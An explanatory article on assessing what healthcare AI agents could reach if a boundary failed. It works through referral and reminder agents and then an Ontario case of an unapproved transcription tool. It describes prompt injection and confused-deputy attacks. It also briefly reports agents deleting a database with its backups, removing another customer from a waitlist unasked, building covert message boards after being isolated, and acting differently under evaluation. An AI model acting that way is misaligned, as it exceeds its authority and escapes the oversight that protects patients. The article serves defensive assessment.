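# Blast-radius assessment for AI agents in healthcare: what an agent could reach if a boundary failed

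## What a blast-radius assessment asks

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to query databases, fill in forms, change records and send messages, often in several steps with no person in between. Three kinds matter most here. An ambient scribe listens to a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the clinical note. A prior-authorisation agent gathers evidence from the chart and submits the request that an insurer must approve before it pays for a treatment. A patient-messaging agent reads patients' messages from a hospital's online portal and drafts or sends the replies.

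A blast-radius assessment estimates what an AI agent could read, change or send if one of the controls around it stopped working. Software engineers borrowed the phrase from explosives to describe how much of a system a single fault can damage. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of US health organisations, explains in its *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) why agents can do more harm than older AI tools. A clinician can ignore a bad recommendation from an older tool, but an agent may have queried records, altered data and sent messages before anyone knows something is wrong.

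### One agent, described twice

Suppose a group of clinics with 60,000 patients runs an agent that drafts referral letters. When a physician refers a patient to a cardiologist, the agent reads that patient's diagnoses, medications and recent test results and writes a letter for the physician to sign. Once signed, the letter goes to the cardiologist by fax.

The same agent can also be described by its credentials and its place on the network. Its account on the clinics' electronic health record (EHR), the system that holds the charts, can read every kind of entry for all 60,000 patients and create or update documents in any chart. It also has a password for the fax gateway, which will dial any number. A firewall rule allows its server to connect only to the EHR, the fax gateway and the company that hosts the language model. Without that rule, the server could connect to any address on the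 internet.

The agent's *designed scope* is what its makers intend it to read and do, in this case the letter-writing task. Its *granted access* is what its credentials formally allow, in this case the account, the fax password and the tools that use them. Granted access is often broader than the task needs.

A set of boundaries keeps the agent to its task. A *boundary* is anything that stops a request: a permission check, a network restriction, a patient filter, an approval step, or the separation between *tenants*, the customer organisations that share one supplier's system. The referral agent has three. A filter in its software attaches the current patient's identifier to every query, so the EHR returns only that patient's entries. A signature check in the same software holds each fax until the physician has signed. The firewall rule limits where data can go. A line in the agent's prompt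 telling it to open only the current chart would not count as a boundary. As Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, "Authority, not instruction, defines blast radius." Such a line changes the text the model reads, but the program around the model keeps every credential it had.

The *reachable surface* is the data, systems, actions and destinations open to the agent while every boundary holds. The referral agent can open only one chart at a time, but it can see the whole chart, including psychiatric notes that a cardiologist may not need. *Reach after a failure* is what is open to the agent once one or more named boundaries have stopped working. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential result the agent can produce before an independent person or system has to decide again.

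| Boundary that fails | Charts open to the agent | Where their contents can go without a signature | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 at a time | EHR, model host | A document overwritten in one chart |
| Patient filter | 60,000 | EHR, model host | Documents overwritten in any chart |
| Firewall rule | 1 at a time | Any internet address | One patient's chart disclosed |
| Patient filter and signature check | 60,000 | EHR, model host, any fax number | Charts faxed to strangers |
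| Patient filter and firewall rule | 60,000 | Any internet address | Every chart disclosed |

Even with everything working, the worst outcome is that the agent could overwrite a document it did not write, such as a surgeon's operation report. Its account has the right to update such documents, and nobody signs off on an update. This is more serious than a bad letter, which the physician has a chance to catch.

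The patient filter and the signature check also run in the same software, so one faulty release could remove both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables several boundaries because they depend on the same component. How many of the 60,000 charts the agent would get through depends on the *time to stop*, the time from its first wrong action until someone has cut off its access. The table only defines these terms. Working out the figures for a real deployment requires a map of every credential and route.

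### How software gets into a patient record

A person logs in to an EHR with a name and a password. Software usually presents an *access token*, a string of characters that an authorisation server issues. The EHR accepts the token as proof of certain permissions until it expires. Some programs also hold a *refresh token*, which lets them get new access tokens after the user has left. When a program is not acting for a user, it uses a *service account*, a login that belongs to software.

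Much of this traffic runs over FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard interface to health records. FHIR sorts a record into resource types, such as Observation for test results and vital signs, or Encounter for visits. *SMART App Launch* (2023), published by HL7, the standards body behind FHIR, defines how a token carries permissions as labels called scopes. A scope names a level, a resource type and a set of actions, with one letter each for create, read, update, delete and search. For example, `patient/Observation.rs` lets a program read and search one patient's observations.

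The level makes the largest difference to reach.

| Scope begins with | Whose records it opens | What sets the outer limit |
|---|---|---|
| `patient/` | One patient's | The patient in context, usually whoever's chart is open when the program starts |
| `user/` | Those of every patient the logged-in user can see | The user's own permissions |
| `system/` | Those of every patient the server allows this program, with no user present | A policy that administrators configure in advance |

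The referral agent's account corresponds to the scopes `system/*.rs` and, for the letters, `system/DocumentReference.cu`. The asterisk stands for every resource type, and HL7 lists `system/*.rs` as the scope for exporting all the data on a server in bulk. An agent started from the physician's own session with `patient/*.rs` could read everything it needed for the same letter.

Even carefully chosen scopes can allow more than the task requires. A program that records blood pressures needs `patient/Observation.c`, which HL7 points out also lets it add any other observation. A wildcard covers resource types that the server does not yet offer, so a program approved when the server held only demographics could later read genetic data. Narrower scopes exist, such as for laboratory results alone, though HL7 still classes some of the finer filters as experimental. HL7 advises developers not to use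 wildcards merely for convenience, but also describes broad access as consistent with common practice.

A scope does not show how many patients' records an agent can reach, because neither SMART nor FHIR has a way to express the underlying permissions of the user or the program. Two hospitals can issue the same `system/` scope to the same product, yet it can give access to a single clinic's patients at one hospital and the entire patient population at the other. An assessor therefore has to read the token together with the server's policy.

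Excess access builds up outside the EHR as well. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), a paper on coding agents, lists recurring gaps between what an organisation has asked an agent to do and what the agent can do, including connectors that expose bulk or administrative functions and credentials that remain valid after the task ends. The title refers to the public catalogue that assigns CVE numbers to software flaws. Software updates rarely close such gaps, because usually nothing in the software is broken, so the remedy is to take authority away from the agent. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national security agencies give the everyday examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

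*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company. One agent had 12 API keys (passwords for software services) in a settings file, and any process on the same machine could read a second agent's stored credentials. The company then moved the keys into a separate program that makes requests on the agent's behalf, and limited each type of agent to a list of approved network destinations. This is one security executive's account of one fleet, so we can't tell from it how common such problems are, but the company's subsidiaries serve major hospital networks.

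### How an agent comes to act for someone else

Broad access would matter less if an agent only ever followed its owner's instructions. *Prompt injection* is text in a document or message that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening model to approve it for interview. The applicant can do this without access to the screening system. Hospitals take in outside text all day, including the faxes, records from other providers, intake forms and portal messages that the Health Sector Coordinating Council mentions. The referral agent reads charts that already contain such material.

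Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text and predict what comes next. A database can keep a query separate from data such as a customer's name, so programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands through a web form. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely, and recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

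A *confused deputy* is a trusted program induced to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the story behind the name. A computing company had given a compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user entered the name of that file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data. The user had no right to change the file, but the compiler had no way to indicate whether it was acting for itself or for the user. Hardy insists that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone granted the compiler the extra permission.

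According to David C, a prompt injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct use of the agent's tools could do in the worst case. Assessing the referral agent therefore means checking which of the three boundaries would still stop such an attacker. The patient filter would, provided it is ordinary code that the model cannot switch off. There is effectively no filter if the model chooses which patient identifier to send.

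An agent can give people access to data they aren't authorized to see, even without an attack. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), an interview study, a healthcare governance professional describes a colleague who is allowed to see protected health information (PHI, the US legal term for identifiable patient data), builds an agent and shares it with someone who isn't. Every login is valid, yet, as the interviewee puts it, "now I get access to the PHI by using that agent".

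### With the controls working, and after one has failed

The closest published vocabulary to the one used here comes from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for security managers that uses three terms. *Reachable surface* is the data, systems, actions and outside destinations open to the agent. *Effective blast radius* is "the harm still possible after security controls are enforced". *Maximum completed effect* has the meaning given above.

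OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It can read sensitive records and prepare a message to someone outside the company. Requiring a person to approve each message limits what the agent sends, but the agent has still read the records and could still disclose them by another permitted path. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting data access as well as outgoing actions. The timing of human review also matters. The Health Sector Coordinating Council would place an automated prior-authorisation agent at level three or higher on its five-level scale of autonomy even if staff review every decision afterwards, because the agent has already acted by then. A later review can shorten the time an error stands, but it does not reduce the largest effect the agent can have before the review.

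To estimate "effective blast radius", OpenAI asks teams to assume that the agent is mistaken or manipulated but that the controls around it work. The blast-radius assessment described here measures "reach after a failure", which assumes that a named control has failed as well. For the referral agent, the first row of the table gives the effective blast radius, and the rows below it give the reach after a failure.

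A company that kept only OpenAI's figure could not tell what its safety depends on. If the referral agent had a token for one patient instead of the service account, the first row would still show one chart at a time. But if the patient filter failed, the agent could reach 60,000 charts with the service account and only one with the token. Because the effective blast radius is the same either way, it gives whoever would pay for the move to narrower tokens no reason to do so.

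An assessment needs to name the boundary that failed and assume that the others still hold. If it assumes that everything fails at once, almost any agent looks catastrophic, a tested firewall counts no more than a missing one, and the result cannot help anyone choose between two products. Measuring reach after a failure also leaves out harm that an agent can cause without any failure, like the overwritten operation report. An incident that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed in August comes close to this category. A user asked an AI assistant for places in gym classes, and the assistant removed another customer from a waiting list to get them. The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the assistant could not reverse it.

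Effective blast radius helps a company decide whether to switch an agent on and which everyday errors to prepare for. Reach after a failure shows where to reduce access, which boundary needs a backup, and how many patients the company might have to notify under health-privacy law.

Jarmak relates a case in which the first kind of estimate would have been badly misleading. In spring 2026 a software practitioner reported that an agent had deleted a live database in nine seconds. The agent's credential also gave it access to the backups, which the practitioner could not recover. The story is self-reported, but any company can check its own systems for the same flaw, a single credential that opens two data stores everyone expected to fail separately.

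### Threat models, privacy assessments and model evaluations

Most health-data companies already run reviews that overlap with this one. A *threat model* sets out who might attack a system and by what route. OpenAI advises teams to trace the path from untrusted text to a consequential action and then find the independent boundary that limits it. For the referral agent, a threat modeller would ask whether a fax from another clinic could carry hidden instructions. A blast-radius assessor considers causes only to judge whether two boundaries might fail together. If the patient filter fails, the agent can reach the same charts whether the cause was an attacker, a bad update or an administrator's typing error, so the method still works when nobody has thought of the attack.

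A *privacy impact assessment* mainly examines whether an intended use of personal data is acceptable. Here, that includes whether the clinics may send chart extracts to the company that hosts the model, whether patients know, and whether the letter needs each item. Careful privacy officers also look at safeguards, but the referral agent can pass an assessment that follows the intended flow of data without anyone learning that its account can open 60,000 charts.

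A *model evaluation* measures how an agent tends to behave. Jarmak cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2026), who built 328 workplace tasks with planted risks and ran them on 20 combinations of model and surrounding software, for 6,560 trials in all. Prespecified signs of unsafe conduct appeared in 68.0 percent of trials, and in 66.22 percent the agent behaved unsafely and also finished the task. The tasks were designed to tempt the agent, and Jarmak warns against reading these figures as a rate of incidents in production. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. This doesn't affect findings about access, because a token opens the same records whether or not the model has detected a test.

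A well-behaved agent can also have wide reach. The Health Sector Coordinating Council separates an AI system's freedom to decide from its ability to act, and warns that a closely supervised assistant with tools may be more dangerous than a more autonomous system without them. An evaluation can help estimate how often the referral agent will try to open the wrong chart, but whether an attempt exposes one patient or 60,000 depends on what the agent's account can access.

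## How to map and calculate what an agent could reach

The referral agent was easy to assess because it had one EHR account, one server and three boundaries. A working deployment can have dozens of credentials and connections, so an assessor needs a procedure. The assessor first lists everything the agent holds or can contact and draws it as a graph, labeling each blocked route with the boundary that blocks it and the component that enforces that boundary. The assessor then removes the boundaries on paper, one at a time and then in pairs, and records what the agent could newly read, change or send.

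Calculating what an agent could reach does not require predicting what it will do. A map of fixed permissions is finite, so a search through it always ends with an answer. By contrast, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove in *SoK* that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether the agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions. If such a checker existed, someone could take any computer program and build an agent instructed to simulate it and to delete the system's files if and only if the program finishes. The checker's verdict on the agent would then settle whether the program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can solve it. The theorem only rules out a checker that works for every agent, so someone might still prove a simple agent safe.

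The worked example is an invented agent that reminds patients of appointments. A health-data company runs it for a group of clinics with 50,000 patients, 200 of whom come in on a typical day. Each evening the agent reads the next day's 200 appointments and drafts a text message for each. A receptionist checks the drafts and sends them from a separate messaging system. The language model runs on the company's own servers, so in normal use the agent sends nothing outside the company.

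### List everything the agent holds or can contact

The list covers identities, tokens, tools, network routes, data stores and downstream services. The reminder agent has a service account on the EHR. Its token has the scope `system/*.rs`, which lets the agent read every chart. It has one tool for searching appointments and another for writing drafts. Its server is on a network connected to the internet. The data stores are the EHR and the queue of drafts, and the downstream service is the receptionist's messaging system.

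Logs of past activity are a poor source for a list of what an agent could reach, because they leave out permissions the agent has not used. A manipulated agent could use any of these. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used only 1 percent of their permissions.

The assessor also has to check what further access the agent could gain with each credential. Jarmak describes an agent that cannot delete a backup directly but may still be able to take on an administrator's role, edit the policy that sets its permissions, or get a helper service with wider rights to delete it.

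Procedures for updates and emergencies are easy to overlook, and they can be the weakest route. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) analysed a protocol from their own security company that splits control over high-risk actions. The ordinary route required five separately controlled parts to cooperate before an action could go through, but a route that began by replacing a certificate required only three.

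Other organisations and other agents also belong on the list. Governance staff interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* worried that an outside company's agent might connect to a fourth or fifth party without authorisation. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) says that one agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats every message channel as two-way, because even a reply can carry a hidden instruction. If a second agent translated the reminder drafts into Spanish, its accounts would belong on the map too.

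### Draw the routes, including the blocked ones

Each item on the list becomes a point on the graph, and an arrow between two points means that a request or some data can pass. Most network diagrams leave out connections that do not work. Here they matter most, because they are what a failure opens. The reminder agent's routes look like this:

| Route from the agent | Status | Component that enforces the block |
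|---|---|---|
| Read the next day's appointments | Open | |
| Write to the draft queue | Open | |
| Read anything else in the 50,000 charts | Blocked by the record filter | A data service in front of the EHR |
| Send data to an internet address | Blocked by the network restriction | The firewall |
| Change a chart | Blocked by the EHR's permission check | The EHR |
| Send a text message to a patient | Blocked by the receptionist's check | The receptionist |

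When a person enforces a boundary, the assessor should find out how well they do it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93 percent of its coding agent's permission requests. Nearly all of those requests may have been harmless, but a receptionist's record of never rejecting a draft is still weak evidence that the check works.

A full assessment would remove all four boundaries in turn. To keep the arithmetic short, the example removes only the record filter and the network restriction. The map also assumes that each boundary works as configured, which only live testing can confirm.

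### Remove the boundaries one at a time, then in pairs

Let F be the set of boundaries that have failed, and let R(F) be everything the agent can then reach. R(∅) is the reachable surface, which is what the agent can reach when no boundary has failed. For a single boundary b, R({b}) minus R(∅) is what b alone protects.

"Failed" here means the boundary lets everything through. A boundary can also break by blocking everything, which would leave patients without reminders but would not widen the agent's reach.

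For the reminder agent, the four results are:

- R(∅): read 200 appointments and write drafts.
- R({filter}): also read 50,000 charts.
- R({network}): also send data on 200 patients to any internet address.
- R({filter, network}): also send 50,000 charts to any internet address.

If both boundaries fail, the agent can read all the charts and send them out, which neither failure allows on its own. An assessor who only marked which places the agent could reach would miss this, because the charts would already be marked for the filter failure and the internet for the network failure. Wu and colleagues make the same criticism of ordinary graph searches, which cannot tell a route that needs two conditions at once from a route that needs either. The assessor can avoid the mistake by recording complete effects: what the agent does, to which data, and who receives it.

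Removing a boundary can only add routes, so R(F) never shrinks as F grows. This makes the calculation much shorter when there are many boundaries.

### When one component enforces several boundaries

So far the record filter runs in a data service and the network restriction in a firewall. Suppose the company now buys a gateway, a program that every request from every agent must pass through, and moves both rules into it. The routes and the four results stay the same. But one bad update to the gateway can now take the agent straight from R(∅) to R({filter, network}), so the two boundaries count as one in the assessment.

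Suppose, for illustration, that each boundary is down one day in a hundred. If the faults are independent, both are down on about one day in 10,000. But if both boundaries rely on a gateway that is down one day in a hundred, both are down on all of those days.

Two boundaries on separate machines can still fail from a common cause. Wu and colleagues count components under common control as one. In their view, a second component adds no independent protection if whoever controls the first can also change the second's rule, supply all the inputs it accepts, switch it off or route around it. At a health-data company, the common cause might be one administrator's login or one cloud account. The assessor can look for it by asking who can change the settings of each component in the table of routes.

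A gateway can still be a good choice. One gateway that a good team maintains may fail less often than two neglected services, and it makes every route easier to check. The company only has to count a gateway failure as one failure.

### How many records, and how quickly

R(F) describes what is open to the agent, but copying 50,000 charts takes time. The number of records the agent can take is at most

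min(N, r × t)

where N is the number of records available, r is how many it can read per second, and t is the time to stop. Suppose the record filter has failed and the EHR answers the reminder agent's queries at ten charts a second. A limit of one chart a second would change the result as follows:

| Reading speed | Stopped after 15 minutes | Stopped after 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 charts a second | 9,000 charts | 50,000 charts |
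| 1 chart a second | 900 charts | 7,200 charts |

At the faster speed the agent gets through every chart in about 83 minutes, and after that a quick response makes no difference.

Each of the three quantities is easy to get wrong. N can grow during the incident. If only the network restriction has failed, the agent can disclose 200 appointments on the first day, and 2,000 if the fault lasts ten working days. The speed r may be much higher than the rate of ordinary queries, because the agent's token also permits bulk export. A speed limit belongs in the calculation only if it still works after the failure under study. If the gateway enforces the limit, the assessor has to leave it out when assessing a gateway failure.

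The time to stop includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and cutting off access. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the last step is never instant, because systems keep copies of tokens and finish requests already under way. If the EHR accepts a token until it expires, without checking whether it has been revoked, an agent with an hour left on its token could read another 36,000 charts at ten a second.

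Parkinson and colleagues propose an "elastic" system in which extra access draws down an agent's budget, and the agent loses that access when the budget runs out. In their simulated example, a manipulated coding agent has access to eight private code repositories for between 11 and 18 minutes each. They note that this limits exposure rather than harm, since a disclosure can take seconds. At its speed, the reminder agent could get through 6,600 charts in 11 minutes.

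*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for containing faults that spread from one agent to another. In one test, a household assistant read a corrupted schedule from another agent and acted on it. In the median run, seven faulty commands had already gone to a lamp by the time of a late alert, and 13 more could still be prevented. Blocking the agent that produced the schedule stopped none of the 13, because the assistant had already read it, but withdrawing the assistant's permission to control the lamp stopped them all. So if an agent has passed bad data to others, cutting off its own account may not be enough.

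The stop command itself took 2.3 seconds at the 99th percentile at the busiest site. An agent going through ten charts a second would reach 23 charts in that time. If nobody read the alert until morning, it would reach all 50,000, so a company with a slow response should work on detection first.

Zhan and colleagues also report that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another during security tests, used a shared software repository as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board. A company that stopped timing at the first shutdown would have recorded too short a time.

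### What the formal models prove

Several researchers have defined "blast radius" exactly. The definition closest to R(F) is in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) and concerns chains of delegation, in which a person gives an agent a task and the agent passes parts of it to sub-agents.

Every agent p in the chain has a scope, which includes the resources it may use, and a budget for risk. Every resource r has a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. By default, 40 percent of the score reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, 40 percent how hard the damage is to undo, and 20 percent how sensitive the data is. The *maximal blast radius* of p is the set of resources in its scope whose score fits within its remaining budget:

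BR(p) = {r in the scope of p : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − spent(p)}

Under Muruaga's monotonicity theorem, a sub-agent's maximal blast radius is always a subset of its parent's. A sub-agent's scope is the overlap between its parent's scope and its own role, so it contains nothing that the parent's scope lacks. Its budget ceiling is no higher than the parent's, and whatever the parent has already used counts against it, so its remaining budget is no larger. The same reasoning applies to every sub-agent further down the chain.

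With Muruaga's default settings, each sub-agent gets 70 percent of its parent's ceiling, so if the parent starts at 1.0, the sub-agent starts at 0.7. Muruaga gives a customer's personal record an illustrative score of 0.72, which would put it just beyond the sub-agent's reach. The theorem doesn't guarantee this reduction, because it also holds if every sub-agent has the same reach as its parent.

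The theorem assumes that scopes narrow at each step, that the system tracks cumulative spending, and that each resource keeps the same score throughout the chain. All three assumptions depend on a gateway outside the model, which Muruaga's threat model assumes an attacker cannot compromise. In the notation used here, the theorem compares R(∅) for a parent and a sub-agent. It shows that delegation will not widen an agent's reach while the gateway works, but it does not give a value for R({gateway}).

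Muruaga's experiments support the claim that a working gateway can contain a fully compromised model. In four simulated workplaces from the public AgentDojo benchmark, Muruaga inserted the attacker's command directly into the agent's run. Attempts to send data out succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time without the gateway and never with it. In a separate test, the gateway lowered the share of users' tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approvals.

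Another of Muruaga's experiments comes close to measuring R({b}). The gateway has a list of pairs of actions that an agent may not combine, such as reading private data and then sending something outside. The full list stopped all 544 data-theft attacks from a second benchmark, InjecAgent. When Muruaga deleted one pair, 39.9 percent of the attacks succeeded, a dependence on a single rule that testing only the full list would not have revealed.

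Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue that permissions describe the wrong thing, since a permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail the agent may send or to whom. They would instead grant an agent a set of *effects*, each consisting of an action, a resource and, where relevant, a recipient and an amount. In their example, an assistant may disclose an expense summary to a manager, Alice, and a receipt contains the sentence "also copy finance-bob". A permission to send mail would allow a message to Bob, but a checkpoint enforcing the granted effects refuses it, however the model interpreted the receipt.

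Each service needs a contract that lists every effect a call to it might have. Wei and Xiong prove that nothing outside the grant can happen if the contracts are complete and every effect passes a checkpoint that compares the contract with the grant. The proof is only two lines long because the hard part is meeting those conditions. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that nobody can prove a contract complete for an outside service whose workings are hidden, and that even one service without a checkpoint could allow effects outside the grant. They have specified the system but have not yet measured one in operation.

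Effects are still the right unit for an assessment, so R(F) separates reading, changing and sending. Wei and Xiong also sort effects by whether anyone can undo them. They would let an agent read and make reversible changes under standing authority, but would require fresh human approval for irreversible acts such as disclosure. Treating all reading as reversible seems too lenient for patient records because, as Parkinson and colleagues observe, information stays in an agent's context after its permission to read that information ends. An assessment should therefore include charts that the agent could read but not change or send.

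Parisel uses "blast radius" differently, to mean the distance between two actions in an organisation's hierarchy, weighted by sensitivity. Actions in distant departments score high, while actions on the same resource, such as reading a chart and overwriting it, score zero. The measure can help a company find agents whose combined access spans departments that ought to be separate, but it can't be used to count patients.

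### Why a list of permissions is not enough

An agent's permission list shows what it could reach only while the check that enforces the list works. The reminder agent has two such lists. The record filter's rules allow it to read the next day's appointments, and the EHR's settings allow its account to read every chart. If the filter fails, the assessor can use the EHR's list to see what the agent could now reach. If the EHR's own permission check fails, neither list helps, and the assessor has to examine what the database would accept to find out whether the agent could also change charts.

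A permission list describes what a component allows when it is working, so it can't show what happens when that component fails. To calculate R({b}), the assessor needs facts from a source other than b. The EHR can supply these facts for a failed filter. For a failed firewall, the assessor can check where the network would carry traffic without it.

A list of an agent's permissions may understate its reach even when everything works. Parkinson and colleagues note that the component which issues permissions "can only measure the authority it has issued". Tools may contain their own credentials, and a confused deputy may let the agent use authority that isn't listed under its name. Removing a permission may therefore do little to reduce the agent's reach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) states formally that reducing an agent's capabilities is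 certain to reduce its reach only if independent checks cover every route.

The formal models mostly leave out failures of the permission system. Wei and Xiong trust the checkpoint code and the service that issues grants. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of permissions that stay open after an agent has finished with them, assumes that the policy engine is not compromised. Zhan and colleagues trust the gateway and the program that coordinates the response. These assumptions are reasonable, since a proof has to start from some, and the papers state them openly. Wei and Xiong also include a table of which theorems fail when each assumption fails. A company can use the table to see which guarantees it would lose, but it still needs the map to find out how many charts that would expose.

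### If anything may fail, is everything reachable?

R(F) depends on which boundaries are in F, and nearly everything would be reachable if every boundary failed at once. When the reminder agent's boundaries run on separate components, one failure can expose either 50,000 charts to the agent or 200 patients' appointments to the outside world. Disclosing every chart to the outside world takes two failures. The company can therefore count how many independent faults each outcome requires. If it puts both rules in one gateway, a single fault there could disclose every chart.

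Some things also stay out of reach whatever fails, because no route leads to them. The company could remove the agent's EHR account and have the EHR write the next day's 200 appointments to a file each evening. If the firewall failed, the agent could then disclose only that file. The export job still belongs on the map because it could mistakenly write too many patients to the file, but the agent couldn't trigger it.

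R(F) does not measure how likely a failure is. A company may have good records of how often its firewall rules have been wrong but little idea how often a supplier's software will fail. The number of independent failures is a rough substitute for likelihood, and its accuracy depends on how thoroughly the assessor has looked for shared causes.

### Keeping the number of combinations down

A deployment with 12 boundaries has 4,096 possible sets of failures. Considering only single failures and pairs reduces this to 78, which is still a lot of work by hand. The assessor can reduce it further by grouping the boundaries by component. If five components enforce all 12 boundaries, this takes at most 27 calculations: 12 for single boundaries, five for single components and ten for pairs of components. Because R(F) never shrinks as F grows, the result for two components includes everything the agent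 could reach if only some of their boundaries failed.

Stopping at pairs of boundary failures is a convention, and it could miss an outcome that needs three independent failures. To check for one, the assessor can repeat the calculation with every boundary removed. If the agent could reach nothing worse than it could when pairs of boundaries failed, the assessor can stop.

If it does open something worse, working backwards from the bad outcome is quicker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* uses *minimal cut sets*, the smallest groups of controls that together block every route to a given harm. The paper considers a hidden compromise that could spread through software releases, stored data, a broadcast trigger or contact between agents. Blocking one of these routes can look like a complete defence while another stays open. Wu and colleagues instead look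 for the smallest groups of separately controlled parts that can together make an action happen. An assessor can use their approach to find the smallest set of failures that would let all the charts out.

### The table an assessment should produce

The finished table has one row for each failure or pair of failures. The same columns work for a real incident, although an outsider may have to write "unknown" in several of them. "Unknown" is better than an empty cell, which a reader could easily mistake for a zero. The table also needs a date, because a new token or a change to the server can make it wrong.

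In the version below, the reminder agent reads ten charts a second. While the boundaries run on separate components, an alert based on the EHR's own audit log lets staff cut off the agent within 15 minutes. In the last row, the company has moved this alert into the gateway along with the two rules, so the alert fails when the gateway does, and nobody notices until the next morning.

| What fails | Enforced by | Read | Change | Send | Most records taken | Maximum completed effect |
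|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 200 appointments | Drafts | Nothing outside | 200 a day | A misleading draft in the queue |
| Record filter | Data service | 50,000 charts | Drafts | Nothing outside | 9,000 | 9,000 charts read without a reason |
| Network restriction | Firewall | 200 appointments | Drafts | Appointments, to any internet address | 200 a day | A day's appointments disclosed |
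| Record filter and network restriction | Data service and firewall | 50,000 charts | Drafts | Charts, to any internet address | 9,000 | 9,000 charts disclosed |
| Gateway holding both rules and the alert | Gateway | 50,000 charts | Drafts | Charts, to any internet address | 50,000 | Every chart disclosed |

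## A transcription tool that joined a hospital meeting uninvited, Ontario 2024

In September 2024 a hospital in Ontario discovered that a transcription tool it had never approved had joined an online meeting and recorded physicians discussing their patients. Unlike the organisations that ran the referral and reminder agents, the hospital had not known the tool was running. The fullest account is *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter that the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, the province's privacy regulator, sent to the unnamed hospital on 27 October 2025. Most of its facts come from the hospital's own breach report.

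### Fifteen months on the invitation

A physician left the hospital in June 2023. While working there, he had used his personal email address, against hospital policy, for the group that held online hepatology rounds, in which physicians discuss patients with liver disease. The organiser never removed him from the invitation, so the rounds stayed in his personal calendar. According to the law professor Scassa, in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*, the hospital deactivated his work email account, but this did not affect the invitation, which had been sent to his personal address.

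In September 2024 the physician installed Otter.ai, a commercial service that records, transcribes and summarizes meetings, on his own device and gave it access to his calendar. On 23 September Otter.ai used the link in the calendar to join the rounds, although the physician did not attend. It recorded a discussion of seven patients being treated in the hospital, then emailed a summary and a link to the full transcript to the 65 people on the invitation. The transcript included the patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. The hospital learned of the recording from that email.

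The leftover invitation had apparently done no harm for 15 months because the physician ignored it, but the tool used it within about three weeks of being installed. A person who still has access to a former employer's meetings usually has no reason to attend, whereas a program set to join every meeting on a calendar will join regardless. Attendance lists for the rounds up to August 2024 would therefore not have revealed the risk.

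### The route into the meeting

Drawn as a graph, the route runs from the physician's calendar to 65 inboxes:

| Step | What made it possible | Missing boundary | Who could have added it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter.ai reads the calendar | The physician's permission | A limit on which meetings the tool may join | The physician |
| The calendar shows the rounds | An invitation 15 months out of date | Removal from invitations when staff leave | The organiser |
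| The invitation supplies a meeting link | The link works for someone who no longer works there | A login restricted to current staff | The hospital's IT department |
| The tool enters the meeting | Nobody keeps it out | A host who checks each participant | The host |
| The tool emails the summary and transcript link | Automatic sharing | Approval before anything goes out | The physician, in the tool's settings |

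Anyone who has a meeting link may be able to join the call. *Who is recording your meetings, and who else can read them* (Heaton, 2026) describes a researcher who used exposed joining codes to get into two strangers' calls.

It is less clear how the tool got past the host. Many meeting platforms have a lobby, or waiting room, where participants stay until someone admits them. The letter does not name the platform or say whether the rounds had a lobby, so someone may have let the tool in without noticing what it was. Vosburg (2026), in *An Uninvited Guest*, tested Otter.ai at Carleton College after a faculty member complained that it had joined a meeting unasked. In those tests, Otter.ai appeared by name in the participant list, and the host had to admit it. Vosburg could not reproduce an unseen entry.

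The tool read the calendar, joined the meeting and shared the notes as it was designed to. The University of Tennessee, Knoxville's help page *Otter.ai* explains that the tool can attend every online meeting on a user's calendar and send notes to everyone who attends. It shares transcripts by default, according to the University of Waterloo's *Stop Otter.ai from joining meetings and sharing transcripts*. Users can have the tool warn participants by email beforehand, but eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* cites a US lawsuit's claim that this feature is off by default. An anonymous user had described a similar incident in July 2023 in Zoom Community's *Otter.AI* (2023), complaining that an outsider's Otter bot had joined a call and emailed the transcript to everyone invited.

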